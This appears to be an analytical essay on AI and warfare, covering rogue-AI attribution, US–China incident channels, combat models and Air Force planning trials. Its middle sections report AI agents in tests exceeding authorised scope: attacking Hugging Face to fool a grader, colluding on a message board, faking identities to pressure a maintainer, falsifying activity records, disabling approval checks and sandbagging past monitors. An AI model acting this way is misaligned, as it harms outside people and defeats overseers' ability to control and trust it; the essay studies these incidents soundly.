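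The designers had also written the second turn in advance, so the AI spread no matter what the players decided in the first. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that reflects how far the scenario had already let the AI spread. Nobody played the AI, so it could not react to the players' moves. The exercise is much better evidence about preparation. If experienced officials don't know whom to call or which systems to switch off, that is a real gap even if the scenario is unlikely. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid identification of the attacker, to see how they help.

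### Finding out who is responsible

Attribution, or identifying who is responsible for a cyberattack, is harder when an AI agent may have acted alone. Investigators have to find out who built the system, who was running it and whether anyone intended the attack. The answers could point to different countries. For example, an American company might have built an agent that escaped from a customer in Europe and attacked a hospital through computers in China.

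Ordinary clues may not show who launched an attack. Suppose investigators first consider China and an escaped AI equally likely, and then trace the attack to servers in China. If they would find such a trace in 60 percent of Chinese attacks and 30 percent of attacks by an escaped AI, the probability that China is responsible rises to two-thirds. These percentages are invented, but a government that confronted China on evidence like this would have a one in three chance of confronting the wrong enemy while needing its help against the AI.

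Widespread sabotage would make attribution harder still. Even if an anonymous threat can deter, a victim of sabotage has to decide how to respond. If a country's training run failed for no clear reason while it and a rival were threatening each other's AI projects, its government would probably suspect the rival before a software fault or its own AI, and might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

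Players in all four runs of the exercise said it would help to have a back channel to China about rogue AI before a crisis began. The two governments had already tried to talk at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, but Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials began discussing an emergency channel again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

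In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks in or by November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as in development.

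Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

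A channel like this could help most in the first hours of an attack, when a government that had lost control of an AI could warn the other government before it blamed the wrong country. But the warning would reveal a dangerous failure to a rival, so the government might delay it. The rival would then have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a state that had launched a deliberate attack could also claim its AI had escaped.

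## Whether today's AI agents keep to their orders

A government's claim that its AI attacked someone without orders is easier to believe than it was a few years ago. In 2026, AI agents taking part in tests broke into several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. None of the agents was superintelligent, but their conduct bears on whether a commander can trust an agent ordered to attack one target to attack only that one.

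An agent's authorised scope is the set of targets and actions that its instructions permit. The instructions in cyber tests resemble military orders more closely than those in most other tests, because they name a target to break into and often restrict the methods. An agent that breaks into the target network and also into a hospital's has exceeded its scope, so it has failed as a weapon even if it is skilful.

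### Tests of scope

OpenAI and the British government tested the same two models and ranked them in opposite orders. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports that in OpenAI's test GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran GPT-6 Astra and Sol in a simulation with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 percent of runs, although nobody had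 asked for one, and that Sol did so in 6.3 percent. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum Group, adds that Astra still left its scope in a minority of cases when AISI spelled out the limits.

The reversal may arise because AISI's percentages count completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as restraint. Suppose both models tried to attack outside their scope in 40 percent of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts and Sol in 16 percent. Astra would then complete an attack in about 29 percent of runs and Sol in about 6 percent, even though both disobeyed equally often.

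A commander would care about the risk over many missions. If missions were independent, an agent with Astra's rate would have about a 97 percent chance of attacking at least one wrong target in ten missions, and an agent with Sol's rate about a 48 percent chance. Real missions might go better with the safeguards on, or worse because an enemy would try to mislead the agent.

Socket also reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 serious flags for misconduct, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. In the flagged cases, Astra read private messages with a credential it had extracted, altered a script to get around a safeguard, and switched off a requirement for approval of each action. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but searched for credentials more often.

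A model that never exceeds its scope in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of 3 percent, since a model with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in 20. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI also rates Astra as significantly safer than Sol in higher-risk scenarios. That rating mainly concerns harmful requests, such as a request for help planning a violent attack, where the safe response is usually to refuse. A general would want an agent that accepts the order to attack and then stays within the order's limits. A model's safety rating could therefore improve while the model became less useful to an army.

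### Runs on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI let agents use the real internet while they worked on a challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in ten of the runs, and nothing outside the scope of the test in the other 112.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
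|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went outside its scope in about one in five runs, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity.

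In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people, and used these false identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm, though it said several cases came close to succeeding. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

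The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the safeguards. AISI accepts much of this. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond its permitted scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

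AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it treated the exercise as fiction. An agent that mistakes real people for characters in a test is dangerous, but it has a different fault from one that knows they are real and deceives them anyway. Reassuringly, no agent tried to break out of the sealed system that separated the test from AISI's other computers.

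### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began the same month, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into one program using one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

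According to OpenAI, the attack from 11 to 13 July reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and the agents downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. A commander in the same position would have learned of an attack on a neutral party about a week after it ended.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. They had worked out the answers to their tasks by a forbidden route, but they expected the grader to check their method. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

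Many of the agents recorded that the attack was outside their orders. One wrote in its reasoning log, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but also that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and it carried on. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

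A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of some private data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

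The agents also took orders from one another. For a time, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and some agents ruined their own chances of passing in order to run experiments for the group. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to unapproved channels. An army that ran thousands of agents would have to worry about a second chain of command forming among them, even without enemy interference.

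An army could not take the agents' reports on trust either. In about 7 percent of the logs that METR studied, agents ran small, successful tests of ways to falsify the record of what an agent had done. Their stated aim was to deceive the grader, and METR saw very little reasoning about hiding from people. But a false record would mislead an officer just as well.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 logs to review, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may contain errors or be too charitable. The broad account is more reliable than the individual counts because OpenAI's own investigation agrees with it.

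### Faulty setups and the agents' own choices

Other developers had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. A malicious package from Anthropic's Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems before release (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In August, AISI and a second testing organisation reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had made further attempts to break into outsiders' systems, some of which succeeded (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

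All of these incidents happened during tests, often with safeguards off, but that doesn't make the testers responsible for everything. The evidence allows only rough comparisons, but impossible tasks mattered a great deal at Hugging Face. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

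The instructions and software around a model also affect how it behaves. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standard ChatGPT setup. But a large force of agents could still include some that attack. If 30 percent of agents would attack without the setup and 0.3 percent with it, a force of 10,000 would still contain about 30 attackers. At Hugging Face, a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

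Training is partly to blame. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time from there. The automated scoring rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack.

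The setup made the remaining conduct possible but did not require it. The five other models in AISI's runs had the same internet access as Mythos 5 and took no unsanctioned action. The Hugging Face agents had clear instructions about the permitted method, and an agent with an impossible task could have reported that it was impossible. The public account of Anthropic's case has too little detail to divide the blame.

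Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model's predecessor had no violations in OpenAI's scope test, so restraint evidently does not improve with every version. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it found the problem and held the model back before the public had it, but a government in the middle of a war might not wait.

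### Threats and tips in prompts

A government that could not rely on orders might try threats, as many chatbot users already do. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School, tested this claim.

Researchers gave five models 198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level and 100 engineering questions. Each question came in nine versions, one plain and the others with an added threat, plea or offer of money. The threats included punching the model, reporting it to human resources, kicking a puppy, and shutting the model down if it made one mistake in 100 attempts. The offers were $1,000 and a trillion dollars. Each model answered every version 25 times, giving about 335,000 answers in total.

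Threats and tips made no meaningful difference overall. Of 80 comparisons with the plain version, 15 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5 percent threshold. But 14 of the 15 came from two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and some were declines. The shutdown threat was written as an email, and the Gemini models sometimes replied to it instead of answering the question. The largest gain was nearly ten percentage points, for one model on the engineering questions, from a story that combined a mother's cancer treatment, a murdered predecessor and a billion-dollar reward. On individual questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, and the researchers could not predict which questions would respond to which prompt.

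This is good evidence against a popular trick, but not much evidence about coercion. Coercion is meant to overcome unwillingness, and these models were already willing to answer. A threat could not give them knowledge they lacked. The threats, such as punching the model, were also empty, and the study did not establish that the models had anything to lose. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they answered exam questions rather than carrying out long tasks as agents.

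The Hugging Face logs contain a better example of pressure that worked. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then stalled. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds" of others. The first agent apparently gave in. Unlike an offer of a trillion dollars, this argument appealed to something the agent was already pursuing.

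### From current agents to a superintelligence

The reports on these incidents describe no agent that refused to attack its assigned target. Many agents also attacked targets that nobody had authorised, either to finish their assigned job or to appear to have finished it. One agent stayed out of the Hugging Face attack because it considered the attack malicious, but nobody at OpenAI had ordered that attack, so its refusal is little evidence that a capable AI would decline an order to fight. The agents' conduct fits Aguirre's argument better, because many of them got round limits their owners had set. METR's analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack found that 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials in general. This is a small example of the theoretical claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

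These failures may not carry over to a superintelligence. Developers can remove impossible tasks, stop rewarding agents for breaking rules and monitor them while they work. A more capable system might also find permitted solutions where today's agents find none, giving it less reason to cheat. However, war would bring back many of the conditions that led to the attack. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the attack when their tasks were harder and they worked for longer. A campaign against a major power would be very hard and long, and some orders would be impossible to carry out within the rules.

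Good behaviour is no easier to extrapolate. A system may behave well only until it can get away with disobedience, or because it recognises that it is being tested. Futurum Group reports that Astra's written reasoning is shorter than Sol's and gives monitors less to work with. It also reports that, under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected by monitors designed to catch this.

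Suppose a government thinks a system is equally likely to be obedient or to be pretending, and that a pretender breaks its orders whenever it fails to recognise a test. If a pretender would recognise half of all tests, a system that passes ten should leave the government more than 99 percent sure that it is obedient. If a pretender would recognise 95 percent of them, the same result should leave the government only about 63 percent sure. A superintelligence might recognise nearly all tests, in which case a perfect record should barely change the government's confidence.

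One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. That is a personal judgement about how fast AI is improving, which the incident cannot confirm. But the incidents do show why it is hard to test more capable systems safely. AISI gave its agents access to the real internet to get realistic results, and they targeted real people. It is now restricting access, which will protect outsiders but may make its tests easier for agents to recognise as tests. With a superintelligence, a test realistic enough to be convincing could be as dangerous as using the system in a war.

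## What models of combat predict from limited AI tools

An army does not need to persuade or threaten a program that plans routes for fuel trucks, and it can test the program on ordinary roads with little danger. Predicting how much such limited AI tools would help is harder. Analysts have tried to do so with simple models of combat and examples from past wars.

The broadest attempt is Burdette and colleagues' RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They divide war into four "building block" contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to an account of the report in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they ask how each contest would change if human brainpower were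 no longer a bottleneck. They call their assessment preliminary.

They assume AI well beyond the tools armies have now, so some of their findings apply to limited tools better than others. Weaker software will not solve a problem that would remain even with unlimited machine intelligence. But a limited tool may not provide a benefit that requires very capable AI, such as a robot that can fight competently.

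### Quantity against quality

For decades, the United States has bought small numbers of excellent, expensive aircraft. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* reports that the Defense Department planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal year 2025, 72 percent fewer than in 1985. Burdette and colleagues think AI could make it more attractive to buy large numbers of cheaper, less capable aircraft instead. In ScienceBlog's example, 950 cheaper drones defeat 300 advanced autonomous fighters, even though each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone.

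The calculation uses the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. It assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft and shoots them down at a constant rate. Suppose a drone shoots down an average of 0.01 enemies a minute and an advanced fighter 0.09. In the first minute, the fighters destroy 27 drones, or 2.8 percent of the swarm, while the drones destroy 9.5 fighters, or 3.2 percent of the fighter force. The fighters lose a larger share of their strength, so they fall further behind every minute.

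Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and can also absorb more losses. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win with about 304 left, the square root of the difference between the two strengths. The sides would be evenly matched with 900 drones, which agrees with ScienceBlog's statement that a threefold advantage in numbers offsets a ninefold advantage in quality. The fighters would begin by destroying nine drones for each fighter lost only if the two sides were equal in number. Here, they destroy about two drones for each fighter lost over the whole battle.

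If the drones arrive in two waves of 475 instead of all at once, the fighters win. They destroy the first wave and still have about 255 aircraft to meet the second. The fighters also win in one-to-one duels, where strength is quality times numbers, with no squaring (Lanchester's linear law). Their strength is then 2,700 against the drones' 950.

| How the 950 drones fight | Winner | Aircraft left | Drones needed to break even |
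|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Drones | 304 | 900 |
| In two equal waves | Fighters | 200 | about 1,273 |
| In one-to-one duels | Fighters | 194 | 2,700 |

British commanders faced a similar problem in 1940. Some wanted to gather their fighters into "Big Wings" before attacking German bombers, but assembling the formations gave the bombers time to reach their targets. A drone force would also need enough airfields, fuel and communications to bring 950 aircraft together. If the opposing fighters used long-range missiles to shoot down just over 50 drones before the rest could fire back, the fighters would win the battle that followed.

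ScienceBlog says the swarm wins "every time", but only because the equations leave out luck. The margin is also thin, because the fighters would win if they were slightly more than ten times as effective instead of nine.

Burdette and colleagues take the ratio of nine to one from a comparison of the Me 262, Germany's first jet fighter, with the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. They suggest this is about the largest advantage in quality that a side can expect against a sophisticated rival. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for an upper limit. Tank losses in the 1991 Gulf War were far more lopsided, although Iraq was hardly a sophisticated rival. Combat models in general have little evidence behind them because researchers have little empirical knowledge of how real battles work. The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, calls this the "Base of Sand" problem.

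AI affects the calculation mainly by removing the pilot. An autonomous aircraft needs no life support, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force could store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog gives an estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

For the same money, a country could therefore have 4.7 times as many aircraft. Under the square law, this would outweigh any advantage in quality below about 22 to 1. If each J-20 were nine times as effective as a robot, 900 robots could match 300 J-20s for less than two-thirds of the J-20s' price. If the aircraft fought in one-to-one duels, the country would need 2,700 robots, at nearly twice the J-20s' price. The case for buying many cheap aircraft depends heavily on getting most of them into the fight together, and on software good enough to keep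 the quality gap from growing.

### Hiding against finding

AI can examine satellite images, intercepted signals and radar returns much faster than human analysts. This should help the side searching for hidden forces, but the side hiding them can use AI too. Burdette and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. It might also deliberately reveal some real forces to add to the confusion.

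An army might hide 50 missile launchers among 450 decoys. If the attacker's software recognises 90 percent of the launchers but misidentifies 10 percent of the decoys as launchers, it picks out 45 of each, and the attacker wastes half its missiles. A better version that misidentifies only 1 percent of the decoys would pick out about five of them, but that number would return to 45 if the army used 4,500 decoys. The outcome depends on whether adding decoys costs less than improving the software.

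Burdette and colleagues also point out that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem. Computer scientists know of no method guaranteed to solve every large problem of this kind quickly. If three sensors each detect the same ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up their reports, and one more object multiplies that number by 121. Software can often find a good answer without trying every combination. Delivery companies plan routes this way every day, although finding the best route is also NP-hard. But in war, an enemy can deliberately arrange objects to defeat the software, a problem delivery companies don't face.

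Lack of information is a more basic limit. According to ScienceBlog, the study points out that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. A concealed army can also make the available information worse. The term "fog of war machines" appeared earlier in *Military Deception* (2019), a War on the Rocks essay on using AI to deceive enemies. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, so the essay suggests that an army could add signs of forgery to its own real radio traffic. An enemy might then dismiss a genuine order as a fake.

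### Commanders, units on the spot and cyber defence

Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep mission command even as software improves. In this system, senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than one commander directing everything from headquarters. They expect it to last because headquarters and local units have different information, and AI would not remove the difference.

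A platoon at a river may see that a bridge is cracked or hear engines on a road that should be empty. Some of this never reaches a computer, and enemy jamming may delay the rest. The theatre commander, who is responsible for the whole region, knows things the platoon does not, such as which brigade is short of fuel. AI could help both of them interpret what they know, but a commander who hasn't heard about the crack might still order the platoon across the bridge.

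US Army War College Press' *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* gives the example of a soldier called Shevchenko, who uses the DELTA combat system. An AI combines heat signatures with supply patterns and flags a ravine as a possible artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike without waiting for a full report, while analysts at headquarters are still studying the wider battle. AI could speed up local decisions in this way, but there is a risk that headquarters might know something about the ravine that Shevchenko does not.

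*Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that AI changes how thinking is divided among people and machines rather than just speeding up the existing process. An army that gave its headquarters new software and changed nothing else could still have the same delays. Central direction is likely to work better where communications are reliable and most of the relevant facts are already in databases, as when moving supplies between large depots.

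In cyber warfare, Burdette and colleagues think AI could eventually favour defenders by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. At present, defenders have to protect everything because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each, the attacker will almost certainly find at least one. With ten flaws, the chance falls to 40 percent. But AI also helps attackers search, and if it raised their chance of finding each flaw to 20 percent, they would find at least one of the ten about 89 percent of the time. An enemy who took over a defender's AI security monitor might also gain access to the whole network. The prediction is about future code, but armed forces will be running old software for years.

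### Prediction and judgement

Sceptics argue that models like these start only after somebody has decided what to attack and why. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make this case in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech summarises as data, prediction, judgement and action. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses an umbrella to explain the difference between prediction and judgement. An AI can predict whether it will rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying the umbrella.

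An AI might report an 80 percent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 20 percent chance that it is a bus. An officer who wanted the best result on average would fire only if they judged hitting a bus to be less than four times as bad as destroying a launcher was good. If the AI became 90 percent sure, that limit would rise to nine times. The officer would still have to decide how to weigh the passengers' lives against destroying the launcher.

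Goldfarb and Lindsay think that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and that both may be scarce in war. They expect wars fought with AI to involve uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy. An army may have no data on the war it is about to fight, unlike an online shop, which can learn from millions of similar purchases. The enemy will also try to corrupt whatever data the army has.

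Lindsay extends the argument to politics in *The More Dismal Science* (2024), a response paper for an economics conference. He starts from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, who described war as a continuation of politics by other means. A more efficient army may still lose if its government has less resolve than the enemy's. Lindsay's examples are the American failures to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

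He then uses the bargaining model to show that AI can affect a country's power, the costs of war, what each side demands and how much each side knows. These effects can work against one another. For example, a state that secretly adopts a powerful tool may demand more than its unsuspecting rival will concede, and so start the kind of war Fearon attributes to private information. Revealing the tool might prevent the war but could also show the rival how to defeat the tool.

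Using machines instead of soldiers can also make a threat less convincing. Lindsay points out that the target cannot tell whether the attacker is using robots because they work well or because it fears casualties. If the target suspects the second reason, it may try to kill the attacker's civilians. He cites evidence that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

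In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay goes further, arguing that technology cannot automate the military's full cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, because judgement guides all of it. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero. The agents that attacked Hugging Face count against the first claim, because they went through the whole cycle without asking a person. But their judgement was terrible, which supports Lindsay's warning about relying on AI judgement. The argument about limited tools does not depend on his AGI forecast, because people still make the judgements when they use such tools.

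The best reply to the sceptics is that many military tasks need little new judgement. Once a commander has decided which artillery units have priority, getting ammunition to them mostly requires prediction and calculation. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* identifies this as a promising use for AI, along with shortening the 72-hour cycle in which American planners prepare each day's air missions. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) adds that headquarters have become too large to coordinate well, and that AI agents could take over routine staff work. That would make organisations simpler, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make them more complex. Staff would still need to spend some of the time saved checking the agents.

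A limited tool can also have large political effects. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in general-purpose AI being seen as important, gives the example of the marine chronometer, an accurate clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Merchants wanted it for trade, but it also helped European navies reach places that had been safe from them. People still decided where the ships should go. Lindsay's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a tool will produce the political result its owner wants, but a tool can still change how many ships reach their destination.

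### Why new technology needs reorganised forces

Military historians and planners call the largest changes in warfare revolutions in military affairs. In such a revolution, a new combination of operations and organisation, often driven by technology, makes older ways of fighting obsolete. An essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four components: new technology, new military systems that use it, new methods of operation and a reorganised force. Andrew Marshall, who long directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, wrote that technology only makes the revolution possible. In CSET's example of blitzkrieg, Germany planned its operations around fast-moving tanks and separated tank units from soldiers on foot.

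CSET also compares the American and Japanese navies, which both had advanced aircraft carriers, and credits the United States with better methods for using them. But Japan massed six carriers for the attack on Pearl Harbor, when American carriers usually operated separately. Industrial scale mattered as well as organisation, because American shipyards later built far more carriers than Japan could.

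British air defence in the Second World War is a better parallel for a limited AI tool. Radar could detect approaching bombers, but people had to turn those detections into orders for pilots. According to NDU Press (2026), the flow of information, the command system and simple rules for plotting an interception were just as important as the radar. Without them, operators could have detected a raid and still failed to get fighters into the air to meet it.

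CSET concludes that AI is unlikely to transform warfare in the near term, partly because neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around it. CSET's description of AI as brittle outside its training conditions fits earlier systems better than the agents of late 2026, but better software would not solve the organisational problem. Burdette and colleagues agree that exploiting AI will be as much an organisational challenge as a technological one. For example, an air force that bought cheap drones but refused to risk losing any would gain little from their low cost.

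### Scale, speed and imitation

Under the square law, increasing the number of aircraft in the air adds more fighting strength than improving each aircraft by the same percentage. Take two air forces with 500 identical aircraft each, of which 300 are fit to fly. A targeting tool that makes one side's aircraft 20 percent more effective raises its strength by 20 percent. A maintenance tool that gets 20 percent more aircraft into the air raises its strength by 44 percent, because 360² is 1.44 times 300². The side wins with either tool, but it has about 122 aircraft left with the targeting tool and about 199 with the maintenance tool. If the aircraft fought one-to-one duels, the two tools would add the same amount of strength.

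This advantage depends on how widely the tool is used. If only a tenth of the squadrons had the maintenance tool, the side would have 306 aircraft ready instead of 360, and its strength would rise by only 4 percent. The tool would also add nothing if the air force lacked pilots or fuel for the repaired aircraft. Evidence from actual wars is needed to show whether tools produce gains as large as 20 percent.

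The speed of adoption matters because rivals adopt tools too. SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024) quotes a US government commission's 2021 warning that the country would defeat technically sophisticated adversaries only if it accelerated its adoption of AI for command, weapons and logistics. If an army takes four years to equip all its units at a steady rate, and a rival starts one year later at the same pace, the leader is never more than a quarter of its force ahead. If the leader could equip every unit in the first year, its whole force would have the tools before the rival began. The Royal Navy took more than half a century to issue chronometers routinely after John Harrison's successful clock of the 1760s, partly because the early ones were so expensive.

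Major powers are unlikely to let such a gap last. RAND (2026) describes integrating AI into military operations as a top priority of China's leader, Xi Jinping. New America reports that Russia shares lessons from its war in Ukraine with Iran, China and North Korea, so a state may learn how to copy or counter a tool without fighting against it. A state can also counter a tool sooner than it can copy it. For example, an army that cannot build good software for finding launchers may be able to make thousands of plywood decoys.

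Some military advantages are harder to copy than software. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), James Black of RAND says that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors as well as technical ones. A rival could quickly steal a program that predicts when aircraft will fail, but still need years to collect reliable repair records, train mechanics to use the predictions and persuade commanders to ground an aircraft before it breaks. If both armies already have good records and flexible staffs, buying the same commercial tool may barely change the balance between them.

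## What trials and simulated crises show about AI in planning

Combat models start from an assumed gain, such as a tool that puts 20 percent more aircraft in the air, but trials can measure the gain, at least under test conditions. The US Air Force has held several trials in which software and military personnel plan the same operations. Researchers have also had language models lead imaginary countries through a crisis, which tests what an AI chooses when nobody has made the main decisions for it.

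### How a staff produces a plan

In military planning, a course of action is one candidate plan that the staff puts to a commander. The commander says what the operation should achieve. The staff then works out which forces are available and what the enemy might do, drafts several courses of action, and looks for flaws in each. The commander picks one, and the staff turns it into orders.

Col. John Ohlund, who oversees the Air Force's trials, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences. Four routes, three refuelling plans, three ways to deal with air defences and five departure times already make 180 combinations. A staff in a hurry may consider only a few of these, while software can work out the fuel and timing for all of them,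 though somebody still has to decide whether the target is worth risking the crew.

Ohlund's team divides planning into 13 steps, and producing courses of action is only one of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). If all 13 took 19 minutes each, cutting one step to a minute would shorten the process by about 7 percent. The team hopes to build small programs for the other steps too.

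### The DASH experiments

The trials are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force held three in 2025 and another in July 2026.

| Trial | Speed | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (first half of 2025) | Decisions seven times faster with AI | Better, according to the colonel in charge |
| DASH 2 (summer 2025) | Recommendations in under ten seconds | About as accurate as people's |
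| DASH 3 (September 2025) | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97 percent workable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |
| July 2026 | No figure in the Air Force's account | No figure in the Air Force's account |

The DASH 1 figure comes from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, and the DASH 2 figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. The fullest results are from DASH 3. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools to Las Vegas for DASH 3, and American, Canadian and British personnel also took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electronic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting ship.

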